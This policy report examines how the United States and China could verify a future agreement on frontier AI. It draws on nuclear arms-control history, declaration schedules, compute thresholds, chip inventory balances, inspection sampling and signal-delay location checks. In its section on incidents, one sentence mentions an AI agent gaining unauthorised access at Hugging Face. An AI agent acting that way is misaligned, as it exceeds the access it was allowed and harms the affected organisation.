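On 15 September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1987), President Reagan called them the first new direct channel between the capitals since the 1963 hotline. The centres began by carrying messages that the governments were already required to send each other. *Protocol I to the Agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, published by FAS, starts with notices of ballistic missile launches under a 1971 agreement.

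From 1 January 1990, the centres carried notices of major strategic exercises. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) required each country to give the other at least 14 days' notice of one such exercise a year. The centres also came to carry notices of inspections and data on long-range nuclear weapons, according to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*.

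The centres came before the limits but did not cause them. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, in December 1987, before the American centre had opened. Its negotiators would very probably have finished it without the centres. The practical benefit came afterwards, when treaty officials did not have to build a channel of their own. In a joint statement for the agreement's twentieth anniversary, the US State Department (2007) and the Russian foreign ministry said that the centres were running in time to begin carrying out that treaty and the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

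The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could grow in the same way. But it has no list of events that must be reported, whereas the nuclear centres had one from the first day because earlier agreements defined those events.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans biological weapons outright. It has no formal inspection process, only consultation and voluntary exchanges of information. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union joined but kept developing the weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme.

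Governments later tried to add a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets. Disputes over defensive research and export controls also hurt the talks. Drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Daley also stresses a physical difficulty. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons.

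Governments can sometimes set a limit before agreeing on how to verify it. The 1963 treaty had no verification provisions, and the 150-kiloton limit came 16 years before the protocol that made it easy to check. In both cases a country could learn a good deal from far away, because nuclear explosions release radioactive debris or shake the ground. Work on biological weapons can take place inside an ordinary laboratory without any sign that a satellite or seismograph would detect. An early ban is therefore most dangerous when outsiders cannot see a breach. Large training runs are easier to see than the fermenters used to make biological weapons, but a satellite cannot tell a forbidden run from a permitted one in the same building.

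### Two kinds of nuclear verification

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons issues, write that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse checks inside a state with checks between states. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work inside states, where they examine civilian nuclear programmes and try to detect quickly whether anyone has diverted enough material to matter for a weapon. In arms control, rivals agree on limits for their own forces and then judge whether the other side is complying. The methods range from very intrusive inspection, as under the INF Treaty, to remote sensors, as in the test-ban monitoring network.

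An agreement between the United States and China would need both systems, because companies own most of the chips but the promise would be between rival governments.

| Step in an AI agreement | Closer nuclear model | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging declarations | Arms control | Two rivals owe each other the same information |
| Counting chips | IAEA | Inspectors compare civilian records with stocks and look for what is missing |
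| Checking what chips do | IAEA | One site can do permitted and forbidden work |
| Measuring models and research speed | Neither | Nuclear inspectors count and measure objects, not scientific progress |
| Inspecting sites | Both | Rivals' visits, as in arms control, but to commercial plants |
| Responding to a breach of a limit | Arms control | Neither country would accept a higher authority |

The last row shows why an AI agreement could not simply copy the IAEA. The agency reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto the council's decisions. If one of them broke an AI agreement, the other would have to respond on its own, as the superpowers had to in 1961.

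Panda and McKeon argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than missing technology has. The history of the test ban mostly supports this, though in 1963 seismic monitoring was weak enough that opponents of a full ban had a reasonable argument.

### Precedents between the United States and China

The two countries have never had a bilateral arms control treaty with inspections, and have worked together on verification mainly in larger groups. A Chinese expert was attending the Group of Scientific Experts by July 1986, as Console's photographs show. Both countries signed the 1996 test-ban treaty, but neither has ratified it. Both also belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept international inspectors at chemical plants. These inspections may be the closer precedent for data centres because chemical plants also have ordinary commercial uses.

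American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began a direct exchange programme in 1994, with a narrower purpose and less money than the American programme with Russia. It ended later that decade amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. Similar suspicions could end joint work on AI, even if the work went well.

Researchers from the United States and China are now writing about verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation and discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. The paper shows that specialists can agree on an agenda, but it does not commit either government.

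### How far the comparison with AI holds

The superpowers faced a smaller version of the dual-use problem that AI chips pose. In the 1970s some engineers wanted to use nuclear explosions for peaceful work such as digging canals, but any such explosion could also serve as a weapons test. In a companion treaty of 1976, the two governments applied the 150-kiloton ceiling on weapons tests to individual peaceful explosions as well, without trying to judge the purpose of each one. A cap on the size of training runs, whatever their purpose, would follow the same principle.

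This was easier for explosions than it would be for AI, for two reasons. Peaceful explosions had little economic value, and neither country has carried one out since the treaty came into force in 1990, according to NTI's *PNE Treaty*. AI chips, by contrast, earn money every day. Measuring an explosion's yield also reveals fairly little else, whereas data from a computing cluster can reveal a laboratory's secrets.

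Some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity, as Daley notes, whereas the United States leads in AI. On this point, the early test-ban talks are a better guide than START, because the United States was also ahead then. In April 1958 a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe advised that continued testing by both countries would quickly erode the American lead. Three years later the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said his country had resumed testing because the Americans were ahead.

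A limit that freezes a lead appeals more to the country that is ahead, while monitoring appeals more to the one that is behind. If this holds for AI, Beijing would be more reluctant than Washington to accept a cap that stopped it from catching up, and Washington is probably more reluctant to accept monitoring. Negotiators might then get further by offering the two together, with monitoring to start at once and a cap whose terms leave China room to narrow the gap.

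The seismologists took twenty years, which is far too long for AI, but they spent much of that time waiting for governments and working with slow equipment such as telex machines. The Joint Verification Experiment is a more useful comparison. Its first explosion came eight months after the two governments agreed on the idea, and the treaty was in force three years after the talks on verification began. That speed depended on laboratories that had been measuring nuclear explosions for decades, and nobody has comparable experience of checking a rival's data centres.

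Even a three-year wait for a treaty to come into force would be awkward for a limit on AI training. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, but a cap on computing operations would already be out of date when the treaty came into force, unless the negotiators had also agreed on how to revise it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes from the nuclear record that the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could be manageable if governments prepare for them. One preparation Baker recommends is an incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted a limit. The Geneva experts of 1958 had no such system to build on, and negotiators then spent years arguing about a handful of explosions.

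## What each country would have to show the other

Two governments monitoring each other's AI development would need background facts about chips, data centres and training runs, just as the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged test-site geology to make each other's nuclear explosions easier to measure. An agreement's schedule of declarations lists these facts and sets the date for declaring each one.

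### What three proposals have in common

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of joint regulation, would require chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips to register with their governments and accept inspections. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, customers would also need permission to resell chips. Any data centre that trained AI would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database and show that it was running the code it claimed to run.

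MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes into much more detail because it would ban large training runs. Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would show the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could write off working chips as scrap. Governments would also report every run above 10^22 operations before it started and give supervised access to all its training code and data. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in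 writing.

Harack and colleagues begin with the rules that governments might want to check. They assume that there will be training spread over many small data centres, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. The declarations should therefore include both small sites and secret sites. Written statements about each run would matter less than in the other two proposals, because devices in the data centre would record the work as it happened.

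All three approaches need an inventory of chips by site, with someone responsible for each site, and a dated record of the large computing jobs run there. With only the inventory, a government would know what its rival could do but not what it had done. It would also need the inventory to tell whether any job records were missing. This minimum would be enough to prepare for a cap on the size of training runs, but a limit on automated AI research would need more.

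### A fuller schedule

The schedule in the table would prepare for either kind of limit. Its 90-day and 14-day intervals come from the MIRI draft, and the others are illustrations.

| Item | What to report | When | Later limit that needs it | Possible checks | Secret at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Type, number, site and owner; transfers; destroyed chips | At the start, then every 90 days; transfers 14 days ahead | Any limit on computing or training | Sales records, spot counts | Each company's computing power |
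| Chip production | Output by factory and chip type; first buyer | Every 90 days | Cap on new chips | Supplies of memory and machinery, factory visits | Share of chips that work; spare capacity |
| Data centres | Location, owner, operator, main users, power capacity and source | At the start, then after any large change | Cap on training; pause | Satellite images, electricity records | Military use; targets for attack |
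| Training runs | Developer, site, dates, chips, planned operations, any earlier model used | 30 days before the start; final figures 30 days after the end | Cap on run size; pause | Site's chips and power, network records | Product plans, training efficiency |
| Inference and internal use | Share of chips serving customers, internal research and training; first internal use of a stronger unreleased model | Every 90 days; first use within 14 days | Limit on automated AI research | Network records, staff interviews | Research lead, customer demand |
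| Model capabilities | Results on agreed tests | Before release or wide internal use | Limit based on what models can do | Joint tests | Weaknesses, military value |
| Serious incidents | Event, date, model, harm, response | First notice in 72 hours; full account in 30 days | Emergency pause | Victims, whistleblowers | Security flaws |

Companies hold nearly all of this information, so each government would have to collect it under its own laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national rules requiring approval before large training runs and usage reports from data centres, and an international agency to monitor how countries apply them. Some of the American data may already exist. Astral Codex Ten notes that when the Trump administration opened the way for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it required chipmakers to check their customers'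 identity and physical security.

The law would have to specify who reports what. OpenAI, for example, rents its computing, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Without a clear rule, the chips it uses could be counted more than once or left out of the American total. The simplest rule is for the operator of a site to report the chips and the developer to report the run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which companies that rent out computing would also check that a developer had given notice before giving it access to a large cluster. A run would then leave records at two companies, so a developer would need the other company's help to hide it.

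Inference and internal use are harder to define than training. The MIRI draft, written in 2025, concentrates on training because its authors thought the models of that time could do little to speed up AI research. That reason is weaker now that the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" believe companies are close to automating that research. A company could use an unreleased model for AI research for months without starting a training run large enough that it had to be declared. An agreement that covered only released models would have left out Mythos, which Anthropic chose not to release to the public in 2026.

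A first agreement could probably cover only how chips are divided between uses and when a company starts using a stronger model internally. Fist and colleagues want American companies to disclose five kinds of information, including their progress towards automating AI research. Companies have no legal duty to disclose most of this information, and Fist and colleagues think some of it is too sensitive to share with anyone but the US government. The US government is unlikely to send China information that it does not yet collect itself.

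The two governments could build on their September channel to report incidents to each other. The MIRI draft is little help in defining an incident, since it does not require governments to report incidents in general, only to report and halt any run they discover above the thresholds. They could start with unauthorised access by an AI agent, as happened at Hugging Face. The victim would also know about it, so the company responsible could not easily hide it. Theft of model weights is just as serious but a poor starting point, since a government that suspected the other side of the theft would not want to reveal that it had noticed.

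### One data centre and one planned run

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 the United States sends China the declaration below. The site, the companies and all the numbers are invented. Each chip is rated at two H100-equivalents and needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| Entry | Declared | Could China check it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates of a site in Ohio | Yes, with satellite images |
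| Owner and operator | Company A; Company B | Mostly, from public filings |
| Main user | Company C | Only if the companies have announced it |
| Power connection | 120 megawatts from the grid | Roughly, from the substation and lines |
| Average power use | 100 megawatts | Roughly, from waste heat |
| Chips | 50,000 (100,000 H100-equivalents) | No, only an estimate from the power |
| Serial numbers | List held for inspectors | No |
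| Planned run | New model, trained from scratch by Company C | No |
| Dates | 3 March to 1 June 2027 | Hints from changes in power use |
| Chips assigned | 40,000 | No |
| Planned operations | 2.5 × 10^26 | Only an upper bound |

Harack and colleagues think methods that need no cooperation can reveal the broad shape of a country's activity, such as its investment in computing and power. China would get roughly that much information here. If the satellite images showed a 300-megawatt substation, or a second building of the same size that appeared in no declaration, Chinese officials would have a specific question to raise.

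They could also estimate how much training the site can do. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the declared run is possible. But this estimate relies on the declared type of chip, which nobody can see from above. If the building held newer chips that did twice as much work per kilowatt, the images would look the same, but the site could perform 6.2 × 10^26 operations in that time. The images would also look much the same if Company C never started the run and used the chips to answer users' questions all spring.

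### Thresholds for clusters and runs

Negotiators have to choose the smallest cluster a government must list and the smallest run it must report. The two choices depend on each other, because a cluster that would need decades to reach the run threshold matters only if it is used with others. The times below assume that chips operate at 40% of their top speed, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement.

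| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 8 years | 79 years | Difficult at about this size and below |

MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s suits a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach that limit, and they cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents is more realistic for a first agreement that doesn't limit AI development. Outsiders may struggle to find smaller clusters, so a government could leave them off its list at little risk, and the other country would gain little from the ones it did list.

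The minimum cluster size for registration should still fall before a cap gives anyone a reason to split training runs across smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day of their treaty, those of more than 1,000 by day 10, those of more than 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. They estimate that the first steps would cover most chips, because a small number of large sites hold most of them. The register does not have to include every chip. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that under Plan A a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the few chips it could hide.

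The reporting threshold for runs should be well below any cap that governments might later adopt, so that they can see when developers are approaching the cap. MIRI would require developers to report runs at one-hundredth of the level it would forbid. The same ratio with a cap of 10^26 would put the reporting threshold at 10^24. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025, so the number of reports would be manageable but not small.

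A threshold of 10^25 would be easier to start with, because companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe already have to work out whether they exceed it for the EU's AI Act.

Lowering the threshold each year would require an agreed procedure. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A as half a deal, with much detail on making computing visible but no procedures for making decisions.

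### Timing, rounding and publication

The run in the Ohio example would pass 10^25 operations on its fourth day. A rule requiring developers to report a run once it crosses the threshold would therefore give almost no warning. An annual report sent the following January would arrive about seven months after the run finished. The other side would have time to ask questions only if it were notified before the run started.

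Advance notice of a training run is less accurate than a report made afterwards, because runs fail, restart and change size. It also lets a competitor estimate when the next model will appear. The parties could reduce both problems by asking only for the site, month and approximate size in advance, and for full figures afterwards.

Exact figures can reveal more than a developer intends. At full speed for 90 days, the 40,000 chips in the example would perform 6.2 × 10^26 operations. Anyone who divides the declared 2.5 × 10^26 by that number learns that Company C runs its chips at 40% of full speed, which its competitors would like to know. If the company reported only that the run would use between 1 and 3 × 10^26 operations, the same calculation would give a range of 16% to 48%.

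A reporting band that extends both above and below 2 × 10^26 would be useless for checking a cap at that level, because the run could be on either side. Negotiators should place the edges of the bands where they expect future limits. Developers could also deposit a cryptographic commitment to the exact figure, which they would open only if the other side challenged it.

Plan A would put the size of runs in a public database, while the early stages in the MIRI draft rely on confidential annual disclosures between the two governments. Those disclosures would leave out model weights and algorithms. Publishing the data would let more people spot mistakes. Researchers already estimate chip sales from company accounts and other open sources, and they could compare their totals with the official ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an online collection of databases, includes such estimates, last updated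 in November 2026. An engineer at an undeclared site could also see that it was missing from the list, and might tell someone.

Governments worried about sabotage would object to full publication, and so would companies. The 1991 START treaty offers a compromise, in which the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a separate classified agreement. For AI, governments could publish national chip totals, the names of large commercial sites and the approximate size of finished training runs, and share floor plans, chip serial numbers and planned runs only with each other.

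### Military and intelligence sites

Leaving military sites out would be easiest, but it would let a government avoid reporting a large training run by moving it to one. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, for example, does not apply to national defence or, in most cases, to research on systems not yet available for general use, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. The same exemptions in a monitoring agreement would leave out secret government projects and unreleased models, which are what each side most wants to know about.

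Scher and colleagues would still check sensitive sites, but with more automatic equipment and less access for foreign inspectors. They admit that other parties might find this unfair. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would help with new buildings but not existing ones.

Another option is to let each country keep a small number of chips off the list for any purpose and require it to declare the rest. With an allowance of 2,000 H100-equivalents, a country would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations. The allowance would have to shrink over time. If the operations needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in just over five months. Intelligence agencies probably already use more than 2,000 H100-equivalents, so they would have to declare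 some of their sites, at least by location and number of chips. Both governments would find this hard to accept, and negotiations might fail over it.

### How a schedule fails

Two honest governments can give different answers if the definitions are loose. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by a chip's speed with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI by its speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but some other chips may not be. A chip that performs 800 trillion operations per second in either format counts as 0.81 of an H100 by Scher and colleagues' definition and 0.40 by Epoch's, so half a million of them would be about 400,000 or 200,000 H100-equivalents. The difference is twice the size of the Ohio site, and an analyst could easily mistake it for hidden chips.

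The definition of a training run leaves even more room for interpretation. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model on text and 5 × 10^24 to adjust it afterwards by trial and error. Generating the trial answers takes another 2 × 10^25. The run then comes to 0.9, 1.4 or 3.4 × 10^25 operations, depending on what counts, and only the smallest figure is below a threshold of 10^25. The MIRI definition includes every process that changes a model's parameters, such as later fine-tuning. A good schedule would also explicitly count the operations used to generate trial answers, because they can be the largest part of the total.

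Developers could also split a run on purpose. A company might train a model to just under the threshold, stop, and let a subsidiary continue as if it were starting a new project. It might spread the work over several sites or, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, rent data centres in a third country. The schedule can deal with most of this by counting operations per model, including all earlier training of the models it was built from, no matter who did it or where.

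However, a simple running total would cover too much. Many large models are free to download, and a small firm that adapted one to its own use would inherit an enormous total. The MIRI draft has a separate, lower threshold for further training of models that existed before the treaty. A reporting rule could similarly apply only when the added training is substantial, for example above 10^23 operations.

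That solution depends on knowing which models existed when the agreement began, because otherwise a company could present a new model as an old one. On the agreement's first day, developers could deposit a cryptographic commitment to each large model's weights, so that an inspector could later confirm that a model existed by then without having seen it before.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which inspectors check random samples from records that the site has already committed to. The site has to keep these records as the work happens, because a log written afterwards proves little. Both governments could require their companies to start keeping such records now, before the two countries have agreed to exchange anything.

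The largest gap in the historical data concerns chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Even if China declared every chip it knew about, American analysts could not tell whether a shortfall of several hundred thousand came from concealment, poor Chinese records or their own overestimate. The range spans 900,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in just over three days if someone could use them together.

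## Counting chips and finding undeclared ones

Because so many chips are unaccounted for, the two countries would have to start with a baseline inventory, an agreed count of chips and sites against which they can measure later changes. They would then track new chips from the factory, inspect the declared sites, and search for anything the declarations left out.

### Why chips rather than buildings

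Scher and Thiergart want governments to track chips and to treat the search for secret data centres as a supplement. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction of them house AI chips. A developer can also link several modest sites into one cluster, so a government could inspect each building and still not notice the cluster. Chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. If a government knows how many chips left those factories, it can check whether all of them are accounted for, which it can't do for data centres without a similar total.

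A lost chip is very hard to find because it looks like any other computer from a distance. Searching for buildings works better when the hidden cluster has to be large, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be effective above about 50,000 chips. They also suggest gathering AI chips into a small number of data centres. Owners would keep their chips, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

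### The baseline and the yearly balance

Each government would collect the baseline from chip owners, by type, site and serial number, for a single date. With one date, nobody can move chips between visits and show inspectors the same ones twice. After that, an accounting identity links each count to the next:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips = closing stock

Suppose a country reports the following figures for one type of chip, and inspectors then count the stock at the end of the year.

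| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 1,000,000 |
| Production | +300,000 |
| Imports | +50,000 |
| Exports | −40,000 |
| Scrapped | −10,000 |
| Expected stock, 31 December | 1,300,000 |
| Inspectors' count | 1,270,000 |
| Missing | 30,000 |

Nuclear inspectors call such a gap "material unaccounted for". It is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove cheating, because some of the chips may be in transit, or a company may have thrown away broken ones without reporting it. Inspectors should also draw up a separate balance for each type of chip. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so in a combined total, a surplus of 25,000 H100s would hide the loss of 10,000 B200s.

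Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A year after the audit, outsiders still can't tell whether the other 50,000 or so chips were in storage or in China. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in a clean result because it sold the chips. An agreement could avoid many of these problems by requiring owners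 to list chips in storage and by setting a deadline for explaining any gap.

The balance can't correct a false baseline. If a country leaves 200,000 chips out of both the baseline and the next count, both figures are too low by the same amount, so the balance doesn't reveal the omission. Nor does it reveal chips that are smuggled in and never declared. Comparing both countries' records of the same trade can expose some undeclared chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it isn't proof, because customs offices often disagree about goods that pass through a third country.

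Uncertain production figures also limit the accuracy of the balance. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips by the end of March 2026. An error of 10% in those estimates would be about 150,000 chips, five times the gap in the table. American analysts would need the factories' own records to get more accurate figures.

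Negotiators also have to decide who declares chips located abroad. Megaspeed installed its servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. If each country declared only the chips on its own territory, those servers would be missing from both the Chinese and American inventories. Each country could add a second list of chips that its companies own or rent in bulk abroad, with serial numbers to prevent double counting.

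### New chips from the factory

New chips are easier to count than old ones. Scher and Thiergart propose registering the main factories and combining visits with continuous monitoring. They would also track critical equipment, especially the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and they think this could probably prevent secret production for years.

The United States and China depend on different factories. Most of Nvidia's chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and would resist any arrangement that treated it as a state, so the production figures would probably have to come from the American companies that order the chips. Huawei now relies mainly on factories in mainland China, where American inspectors would need access.

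Chips reach customers by several routes, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study of how the United States could enforce its export controls. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from the many small resellers that a few big distributors supply. Auditors could pick chips at random and trace each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak on its own, because sellers can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies. They also propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, similar to the register in the MIRI draft.

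Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. It also finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, chips made after an agreement begins will supply half of the world's AI computing power within about nine months. Governments should therefore start counting chips at the factories, even if they still disagree about the baseline.

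### Inspecting a sample and sealing the site

Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a fraction f of the entries in an inventory is false, and inspectors check n entries at random, each check misses with probability 1 − f. The probability of finding at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of entries are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The table shows how many checks they need for the same chance in an inventory of one million chips.

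| Share of false entries | Declared chips that are not there | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The size of the inventory hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for 100,000. But the sample has to come from the whole inventory. If a country with 100 sites puts all its false entries at one of them, and inspectors visit five sites at random, they have a 5% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they check.

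The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise false entries. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the scheme replaced servers that had already left with non-working replicas bearing manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If replicas like these fooled inspectors half the time, the chance of finding at least one false entry in 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. A stronger check is to verify a running chip's identity using the cryptographic key in its hardware.

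If clerks have mistyped 1% of the serial numbers, inspectors will find about three errors in 300 checks that aren't evidence of cheating. A trial round before the agreement takes effect would show how many errors to expect. Inspectors should also choose racks on the floor and look up their chips in the inventory, since a sample drawn from the inventory can't include a chip that isn't listed.

Once inspectors have counted the chips at a site, cameras and tamper-evident seals can keep the count valid between visits. Scher and Thiergart recommend continuous monitoring where routine visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being removed. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a site could replace a live video feed with an AI-generated one. They suggest placing each camera in view of another and adding laser scanners, as some nuclear sites do, so that a forger would have to deceive several independent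 sensors at once.

Seals also have to allow for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips would have to open a sealed server and report the replacement about 450 times a year.

Inspectors can also ask the owner to send them a few chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had moved the chips abroad would struggle to bring them back in time. A joint office would work better between the United States and China, since neither government would want to hand its newest chips to the other's diplomats.

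### Location from signal delay

A chip can help prove its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, describes how servers at known places, called landmarks, could send the chip a challenge and time the reply. The challenge contains a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key so no other computer can reply in its place.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark sends a signal to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It is usually much closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap.

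Shenzhen, for example, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply to a Singapore landmark in less than 26 milliseconds. If a chip supposedly in southern Malaysia replies in 3 milliseconds, it is not in China. A reply after 30 milliseconds is inconclusive, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Malaysia on a slow connection.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to place a chip in a country or region, but not to tell a declared building from an undeclared one in the same city. The method therefore suits exported chips best. For Chinese chips in China and American chips in the United States, the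 two governments would still need inspectors.

Location verification is cheap, though. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It doesn't work during shipping or storage, because a chip has to be installed and online to respond, so the owner of a registered chip that stops responding should be asked why.

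The landmarks measure the distance to whatever holds the chip's key, so a stolen key defeats the method. If someone extracts the key, an ordinary computer at the declared site can sign every challenge on time while the chip runs somewhere else. Adding more landmarks doesn't help, because the computer really is at the declared site. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has such a key, but they doubt that existing chips could resist the most capable states, which would have physical possession of them. Until better-protected chips exist, location checks will work better against smugglers than against governments.

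American policy is moving towards such checks. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's location during US government audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act, which is not yet law, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

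In 2025, China objected to tracking features in chips. On 31 July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia chips could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

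The Chip Security Act would let officials locate chips but not disable them. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before connecting. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for a tracking chip, also builds enforcement into the hardware. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to remote control. They might accept a device that both countries design and install on the same terms, provided it can report a location but can't switch anything off.

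### Searching for undeclared sites

Inspecting declared sites is not enough. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on them in Iraq and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. To find undeclared AI chips, governments would use business records, people willing to talk, and their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms control treaties call national technical means.

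| Method | Can detect | False alarms | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment, generators, substations | Ordinary data centres, factories | Many sites below 100 megawatts; larger ones with hidden cooling |
| Heat and power use | Whether a site is running, and roughly how hard | Cryptocurrency mines, other heavy industry | Clusters of any size that are a small part of a larger plant's load |
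| Procurement and trade records | Large orders, odd routes, buyers that could not run what they bought | Chips sent abroad for testing, filing errors | Small orders; large ones through shell companies |
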